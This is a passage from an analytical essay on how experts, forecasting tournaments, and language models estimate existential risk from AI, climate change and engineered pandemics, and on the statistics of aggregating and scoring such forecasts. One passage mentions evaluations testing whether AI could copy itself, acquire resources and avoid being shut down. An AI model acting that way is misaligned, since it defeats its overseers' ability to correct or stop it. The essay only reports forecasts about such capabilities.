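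Analysts choose γ using questions whose answers they already know. In a tournament on world politics with more than 2,000 forecasters, values above 1 generally made the combined forecasts more accurate, although values below 1 sometimes worked better. The best value can vary a lot between people. Han and Budescu calculate best values of 0.62 and 3.91 for two economists who forecast the same inflation figure, so one forecast needed moderating and the other sharpening. Analysts can't fit γ this way for human extinction, because there are no past cases. The drift is a good reason to suspect that a median of 5% is too high if the true risk is tiny, but it doesn't establish whether the true risk is tiny.

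### Who answers the surveys

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the participants the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

In December 2024, 19,874 invitations went out and about 10% of the recipients replied. Excluding people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%.

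The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents choose 10%. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the later survey, the share was 51% with the three versions of the question combined.

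The commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the December 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. About three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or higher, which could already be considered serious. However, the survey is much less informative about the lower quarter than about the rest, because 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero and AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers it received stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

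With a response rate of 10% or 15%, the sample may be biased, because people who fear AI might be keener to fill in a survey about its future. AI Impacts replies that such rates are normal for a mailing of this size, and that a later survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. That is a fair defence of the effort it made, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias.

Its other evidence is better. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most usefully, AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very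 little", so committed campaigners can't be the reason for the result.

This test can't rule out a different kind of selection. Researchers who consider all forecasts of superhuman AI a waste of time might ignore the invitation, whether or not it mentions risk. If 15% of those invited respond and half of them give a probability of at least 5%, the answers show only that at least 7.5% of the people invited hold that view. The true share is almost certainly much higher, since it would be strange if every non-respondent disagreed, but the sample can't show how much higher. AI Impacts suggests a good test, which is to pay some people far more than the usual $50 and see whether the reluctant ones answer differently.

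Some biases probably make the estimates too low. For example, people who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Some researchers may refuse to take part because they don't want to help campaigns to slow AI down, which would push the estimates up. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the later survey because their employers publish less than they used to. It isn't clear which way this pushes the result.

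People's choice of field can also bias a survey, long before anyone is invited to take it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of experts may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner, which could raise their estimate of the danger. But someone who thought that AI had a high chance of killing everyone might never have chosen to build it. Similarly, an unusually large share of the people who work on preventing catastrophe probably think it likely. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a meeting of leading figures in that field, the 59 respondents gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Estimates vary even within the field. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which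 covered 44 people, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave much higher estimates than everyone else.

Selection and influence are hard to separate here, because MIRI may attract people who are already alarmed, and people who join may also come to share their colleagues' views. Elsewhere, researchers may give lower estimates if they fear looking foolish for taking extinction seriously. Employers' interests may also affect answers, since talk of danger can advertise a product's power or invite regulation. Anonymous surveys reduce such pressure when people answer, but they don't remove the influence of years spent working among people who mostly agree with each other.

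### An audience and 241 language models

An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much the selection of respondents can change the estimate. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range afterwards.

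The high starting point is unsurprising, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. The question also differed, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out government intervention. They also had people choose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. One range covered everything below 5%, five of the seven were above 20%, and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip".

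The rise is harder to interpret. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range and 6 to a lower one, and newcomers to the subject moved most. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that they may also have felt a higher answer was expected of them. None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

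Language models' estimates vary far less than researchers' do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

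These are not 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text that probably include the published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the companies' later training. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because they are more capable, but a more capable model could also be better at reproducing the published figures. Kauk suggests testing models whose training data leaves out the published estimates. Until someone does that, treating the models' 10% as support for the researchers' 10% may mean counting the same survey twice.

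### Turning many answers into one

Suppose that five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.2% and the median is 1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

0.00001 × 0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.1111 × 1 ≈ 1.12 × 10^−11

fifth root ≈ 0.00646, which is a probability of about 0.64%

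The same five people's answers therefore give an estimate of 12% or of less than 1%, depending on how they are averaged. When one person changes their mind, the effect on the result also differs greatly between methods.

| The five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Highest raised from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.99% |
| Lowest cut from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.26% |
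| Lowest cut to exactly zero | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |

If you think one of the five forecasters is right but have no idea which, you should give each a one-fifth chance, which makes your own probability the mean, 12.2%. The mean is therefore the right number for calculating an expected value if you find all five equally credible. But it barely changes if the most sceptical forecaster says one in ten million instead of one in a hundred thousand, and any upward drift in the estimates carries through to it in full.

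The median protects against careless or eccentric answers, and Han and Budescu cite evidence that the median needs less extremizing than the mean. But it doesn't reflect how far apart the forecasts are. If the two highest forecasters in the example both moved to 99%, the median would still be 1%, which seems wrong if they had good reasons for moving.

The geometric mean of odds gives weight to very small probabilities, because it treats the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 as about as important as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, which isn't generally true of the mean. Han and Budescu describe a study of forecasts on world politics in which the most accurate method adjusted each person's probability and then averaged the results in log odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of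 odds. This gives the method some practical support, but the study used questions with known outcomes, and most such questions are not about one-in-a-million events.

The method's weakness is that a single answer of "zero" makes the combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else says, as the last row of the table shows. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 0%, so anyone applying the method to their answers must first replace the zeros with some small number. That number affects the result, so we again have to guess whether "0%" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

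The mean is the natural choice for an argument that multiplies the probability by the value of the whole future. But in the example, more than four fifths of the mean comes from the one forecaster who said 50%. Using the mean is reasonable only if that forecaster deserves as much trust as each of the other four, and no method of averaging can establish that.

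## What the forecasting tournaments found, and what track records can show

Most surveys collect one answer from each person, who never has to defend it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited specialists and forecasters with proven records, and offered them money to argue with each other about the probabilities for months. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining the specialists' knowledge with the forecasters' skill at prediction would lead them to converge on good estimates. The two groups did not converge on most of the risks.

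### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in the institute's summary on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in its summary on AI, reverses those numbers, which must be a mistake because Hadshar's own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, while 15 studied long-run risks in general. The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier tournaments by predicting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead.

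Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
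3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made any last changes.

Every participant had to estimate the chance of extinction and of lesser catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random selection of shorter-term questions. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some several pages long. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

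### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments normally grade a forecast once the outcome is known. Nobody can do that in time for a forecast about 2100, or at all if humanity dies out. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for all dates after 2030, which grades people on how well they predict each other's forecasts.

Suppose the organisers ask a participant for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. She gives her own probability, say 2%, and then predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will say, perhaps 1% and 4%. When the forecasting closes, the organisers work out the two groups' actual forecasts, which were 0.38% and 3%, and grade her on how close her predictions came. They can score her without waiting for 2100, but the score depends on other people's opinions and not on what AI does.

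*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) sets out the theory behind the method. In its version, the organisers randomly assign top forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other's forecasts. If you expect the other team to look carefully for the right answer, your best prediction of their median is the answer you reach by doing the same. Nobody can then earn more by changing only their own forecast, so honest effort is an equilibrium. Everyone writing 50% is also an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to write 50% does best by writing it too. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, and they advise treating the scores cautiously, as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

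Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that the method has worked elsewhere, for example in forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it did as well as ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI, where there is little evidence for extra effort to uncover. The second became less plausible once the institute published its results, because forecasters in a repeat tournament could start from the old medians and adjust them slightly. They might then agree more closely without knowing any more.

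The people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters by this skill, measured as a "reciprocal score", gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events, this suggests that both groups as a whole were too pessimistic. However, the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

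### How far apart the groups were

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, so most catastrophes by this definition would not be existential. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The figures below are the final medians. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in those subjects.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
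|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the last row was one of his favourite findings. Where forecasters could start from data, both groups arrived at about 1 in 25,000, not far from Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural risks. If experts simply gave higher numbers for anything unlikely, they would have done so for asteroids too. The superforecasters also put the chance of extinction caused by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they are evidently willing to write very small percentages. Asking them for odds might therefore lower their answers less than it lowered the college graduates'.

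The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates overlap a good deal, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.25% or less, which is below the typical superforecaster's estimate, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

Both groups' estimates were far below Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 overall. Part of the difference is that his estimates include catastrophes other than extinction and run to a later date. A commenter on the institute's later work, who is worried about AI, guesses that extremely bad outcomes are about five times as likely as extinction. Even multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by five gives about 2%, still far below Ord's 10%.

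Recruitment may have affected both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meet-up of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, and he recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Both kinds of absence would make the gap in the tournament smaller than the gap between the wider groups. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both could be too high or both too low.

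The groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they were asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. That ranking fits their forecasts. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice the chance they gave one caused by AI.

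### Why months of argument changed so little

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, and the ratio is what matters when someone multiplies the probability by the harm extinction would do. Karger puts little weight even on the halving, because news about AI safety during that time might have reassured the experts.

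Some of the arguments were unproductive. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Other exchanges were more productive, usually when one person pointed out a fact the other had missed.

The format didn't help, because participants typed comments on a website with no moderator to steer them towards the source of a disagreement. Several discussed the experience in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said that people had run out of energy by the time the two groups met. Another said he often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that he never got to know his teammates, who mostly used anonymous usernames.

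Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely when there was little risk of being proved wrong. They would find the result puzzling if participants had methodically weighed the evidence and updated their beliefs. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

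The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence for this. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and high ones for 2100. The worried participants also misjudged other people's views, which is stronger evidence, but it reflects their understanding of their opponents rather than of AI. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts either.

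People who gave high estimates for the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't only about AI. A general belief that civilisation is fragile could explain this pattern more easily than technical beliefs about machine learning.

### The follow-up with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read,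 wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Since the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, 20% and 0.12% shouldn't be taken as the views of experts and superforecasters in general.

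The main task was to find "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. To measure a crux, the organisers needed to know how likely a participant thought it was and what the participant would believe about catastrophe in either case. In one of their illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to the starting point:

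0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least this informative. But the calculation also shows why such questions are unlikely to end the dispute. A concerned participant who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. Two people can expect a question to bring their estimates closer together only if they disagree about what the answer will be.

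One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a probability of about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without one, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. The organisers calculated that, for a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

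Most of the other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would update most on progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on a long war between major powers, which might start a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and most measures of AI capability, though often debated, were weak cruxes. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

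The two groups disagreed less about the very long run. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

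The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the near-agreement might come from either. A survey after the 2022 tournament helps to separate them, because it asked only about extinction. Hadshar reports the medians of the participants who answered it:

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
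| By 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' in the top row but little more than twice theirs in the bottom row, so a good part of the disagreement seems to be about timing. That is still a large disagreement for anyone deciding how urgently to act.

The remaining disagreement was harder to argue about. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This is the reference-class problem again, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

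### What happened to the near-term forecasts

The tournament also included questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) grades the forecasts on 38 of them, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

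Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who insisted on using the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Their reason was that earlier research had found domain experts to be worse at forecasting, but the experts were not worse on these questions.

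Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
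| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but these four questions are not independent tests, because if AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasters are likely to be wrong about all four. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts in each field expected it to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

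Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This comparison is useless for human extinction, because a forecast of "no change" will be correct every year until extinction happens.

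The most important result for the wider debate is that forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. Karger had expected something like this. He told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that people who disagreed about risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts, and when forecasts barely differ, the outcomes can't show whose are better. The lack of a correlation therefore means that these 38 questions were a poor test of the two sides' views about long-run risk, not that those views are equally plausible.

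The superforecasters should probably raise their estimates, since AI has progressed much faster than they expected, but their own answers suggest a limit to how far. When told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 only to 1%, half of what the experts gave without that assumption. They may be just as wrong about what AI will lead to as they were about what it would be able to do, but benchmark scores can't establish that.

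However, a commenter on the tournament's results noticed that Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, which had both done very well in a separate forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that these are only a few cases, noticed after the fact.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel that would repeatedly question experts about AI progress, which should give them longer track records on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts about benchmarks or economic effects are worth making, and that success at them is evidence of skill at similar forecasts. But a good record on AI progress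 will help us decide whose estimate of extinction to trust only if accuracy turns out to be related to views about risk, and in the tournament it wasn't.

Until then, Karger advises anyone who needs a number to do the calculation twice, once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the same policy comes out best both times, the dispute doesn't affect the decision.

### Scoring very rare events

Even a very long track record might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, because of how forecasts are scored. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

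| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 | −0.000001 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0 |

If the true chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of 10,000 but will almost always lose only a hundredth of a point. The Brier score, another common rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so the penalty for the same mistake is only 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen.

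Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G gives 1%. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F's score is better than G's.

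Let ε (epsilon) be G's minimum of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of G's questions have a true probability below it. On those questions, G's average loss is of order ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, the loss is therefore of order ε² or ε³. Meanwhile, luck on ordinary questions makes the scores vary. The variance is about 0.1 per question, so the average over N questions has random noise of about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from the noise, N has to be of order

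1/ε⁴ = 10^8 for the logarithmic rule

1/ε⁶ = 10^12 for the Brier score

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect this kind of overestimation empirically, which is true of ordinary track records but too strong as a general claim. Most of the noise comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on everything above 1%, and the luck would cancel out. Under the logarithmic rule, the test would then need only roughly 100,000 questions, of which about 1,000 would concern events below 1%. A test of only rare events could be shorter still if the exaggeration were severe. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen. If the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none will, so if none do, there is good reason to think the forecasts are too high.

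Karger's team is working on tests along these lines, using rare events of known frequency. He tried one on Rodriguez during their interview, asking for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was far too low, so people don't always exaggerate small risks. Tests like this could show which ways of asking produce better answers, but people who are good at judging deaths from stings may not be good at judging the risk of extinction.

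The logarithmic rule penalises estimates that are too low much more heavily than estimates that are too high. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to choose a number towards the top of their range. An unsure forecaster does best by giving the mean of their range, which may be far above the median. But the rule doesn't reward exaggeration by someone who is sure. A forecaster who is sure the chance is one in a million expects to lose about 0.000015 points by saying so and about 0.01 by saying 1%.

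In any case, the penalty can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose it. A forecaster who cared only about their score would say 0%, since that will be the right answer in every future where anyone is left to add up the scores. The tournament avoided this problem for 2050 and 2100 by using reciprocal scoring. The logarithmic rule could therefore have raised those estimates only through habits that forecasters had picked up on sites that use it, such as Metaculus.

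## Climate change and engineered pandemics: estimates traced to their evidence

Track records can't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, but we can examine the evidence behind each estimate. David Thorstad, who objected to Bostrom's multiplication, does this in a long series of blog posts. By the time of *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), he had argued that leading estimates of the risks from climate change, AI and pandemics were all too high. Climate change is a good place to test that claim because readers can compare the estimate with a very large scientific literature.

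### Climate change

Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In *The Precipice*, he looks for ways warming could kill everyone or cause a permanent collapse, and finds very few. He thinks lower crop yields, rising seas and water shortages could be disastrous without threatening humanity's survival.

Extreme heat is a more direct danger, because people die if the air is too hot and humid for sweat to cool them. But Ord argues that many coastal and high-lying places would never become that hot and humid, even after 20°C of warming, which is far more than mainstream projections for this century.

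Warming could also cause further warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. In a runaway greenhouse, this feedback continues until the oceans boil away, while in a moist greenhouse the climate settles at a much higher temperature. Climate scientists generally think that burning fossil fuels can't cause a runaway greenhouse. They are less sure that it can't cause a moist one, partly because carbon dioxide triggered one in a simulation of a planet covered entirely by water. The Earth may behave differently because it has continents.

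Thawing permafrost and methane from the seabed could speed up warming, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers a catastrophic release of seabed methane this century very unlikely. Such a release would harm people through heat and the other effects Ord had already considered.

That leaves mechanisms nobody has thought of. Ord's best evidence against them is that the Earth warmed by roughly 5°C about 56 million years ago without a mass extinction. He doesn't think this settles the matter, since it is only one case and warming today could be more than a hundred times faster. He concludes that the direct risk looks very small but we can't yet rule it out.

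Thorstad argues that this conclusion doesn't support the number. Ord finds little danger in any of the known routes, so most of the 1 in 1,000 seems to rest on a possibility that he can't describe. If all we know about a risk is that we can't rule it out, its probability might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

John Halstead struggled to get the direct risk of extinction from climate change above 1 in 100,000 in *Climate change and longtermism*, a report he wrote as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. That is a hundredth of Ord's estimate, far outside the factor of 3 that Ord allows for. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Ord's includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* concludes that warming will probably kill many millions of people but probably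 won't doom the world.

Some readers think such low figures are overconfident. One preferred a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, with Ord's estimate at the upper end. A similar dispute over *Climate change*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, concerned whether the IPCC had already allowed for unknown unknowns. A commenter pointed out that the IPCC's statement covered only its estimate of how much the Earth eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Even if that estimate were perfect, we still wouldn't know how well societies would cope.

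How societies cope matters because the more plausible routes to catastrophe are indirect, such as a famine that leads to war. A commenter on *Climate change problem profile* wrote that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance of climate change causing extinction directly. The indirect routes are harder to estimate. *The most important climate change uncertainty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that economic models of warming leave out war and mass migration because they are so hard to model, so these models can't tell us how likely either is. The essay adds that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is very high.

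Estimates of famine also depend on assumptions about how people would respond. Richards and colleagues (2023) calculated that about six billion people would starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8–12°C or more, though that much warming is very unlikely. They assumed the amount of farmland would stay the same, but people facing starvation would presumably try to farm land that had become warm enough for crops.

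Other critics think people take the worst cases too lightly. Bove (2022) reported in Fortune on research arguing that scientists had neglected catastrophic outcomes. *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) criticises longtermists for ranking climate change below pandemics and AI. Neglect of the worst cases is a good reason to study them, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

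Replacing Ord's climate estimate with Halstead's would lower his total risk estimate of 1 in 6 by only about 0.1 percentage points. But if Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high for a risk that scientists have studied closely, his estimates for less studied risks could be even further off. Thorstad describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which the highest estimates are for the risks that are hardest to check. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of those estimates, though a truly new danger would also be hard to check.

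### Ord's evidence on pandemics

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. That is at the top of the range Thorstad found among leading effective altruists, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 between 1% and 3.3%.

For natural pandemics, Ord starts from the fossil record, which he takes to rule out a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century. Civilisation also recovered in regions where the Black Death and similar plagues killed between a quarter and half the people, which suggests resilience. Ord notes that crowding and travel have since made humanity more vulnerable while medicine has made it safer, and he doesn't know which effect is larger. He thinks most of the remaining risk comes from a permanent collapse.

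Thorstad accepts most of this but finds no argument in it for Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000. He doubts that anyone thinks 10,000 repeats of the Covid-19 pandemic would include an existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the right comparison is 10,000 natural pandemics of every severity, some of which would kill a far larger share of the people they infected. The correction is fair, but it gives no estimate of how many of those pandemics humanity would not recover from.

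For engineered pandemics, Ord points to rapid progress in biotechnology, accidental escapes from laboratories, the history of state weapons programmes and the growing number of people who can use the technology. Thorstad disputes few of these facts, but he objects that they show a serious outbreak is possible, whereas Ord needs to show a 1 in 30 chance of something far worse. A thousand-page risk assessment that the US government commissioned in 2014 modelled outbreaks with up to 80 million deaths and didn't mention existential risk.

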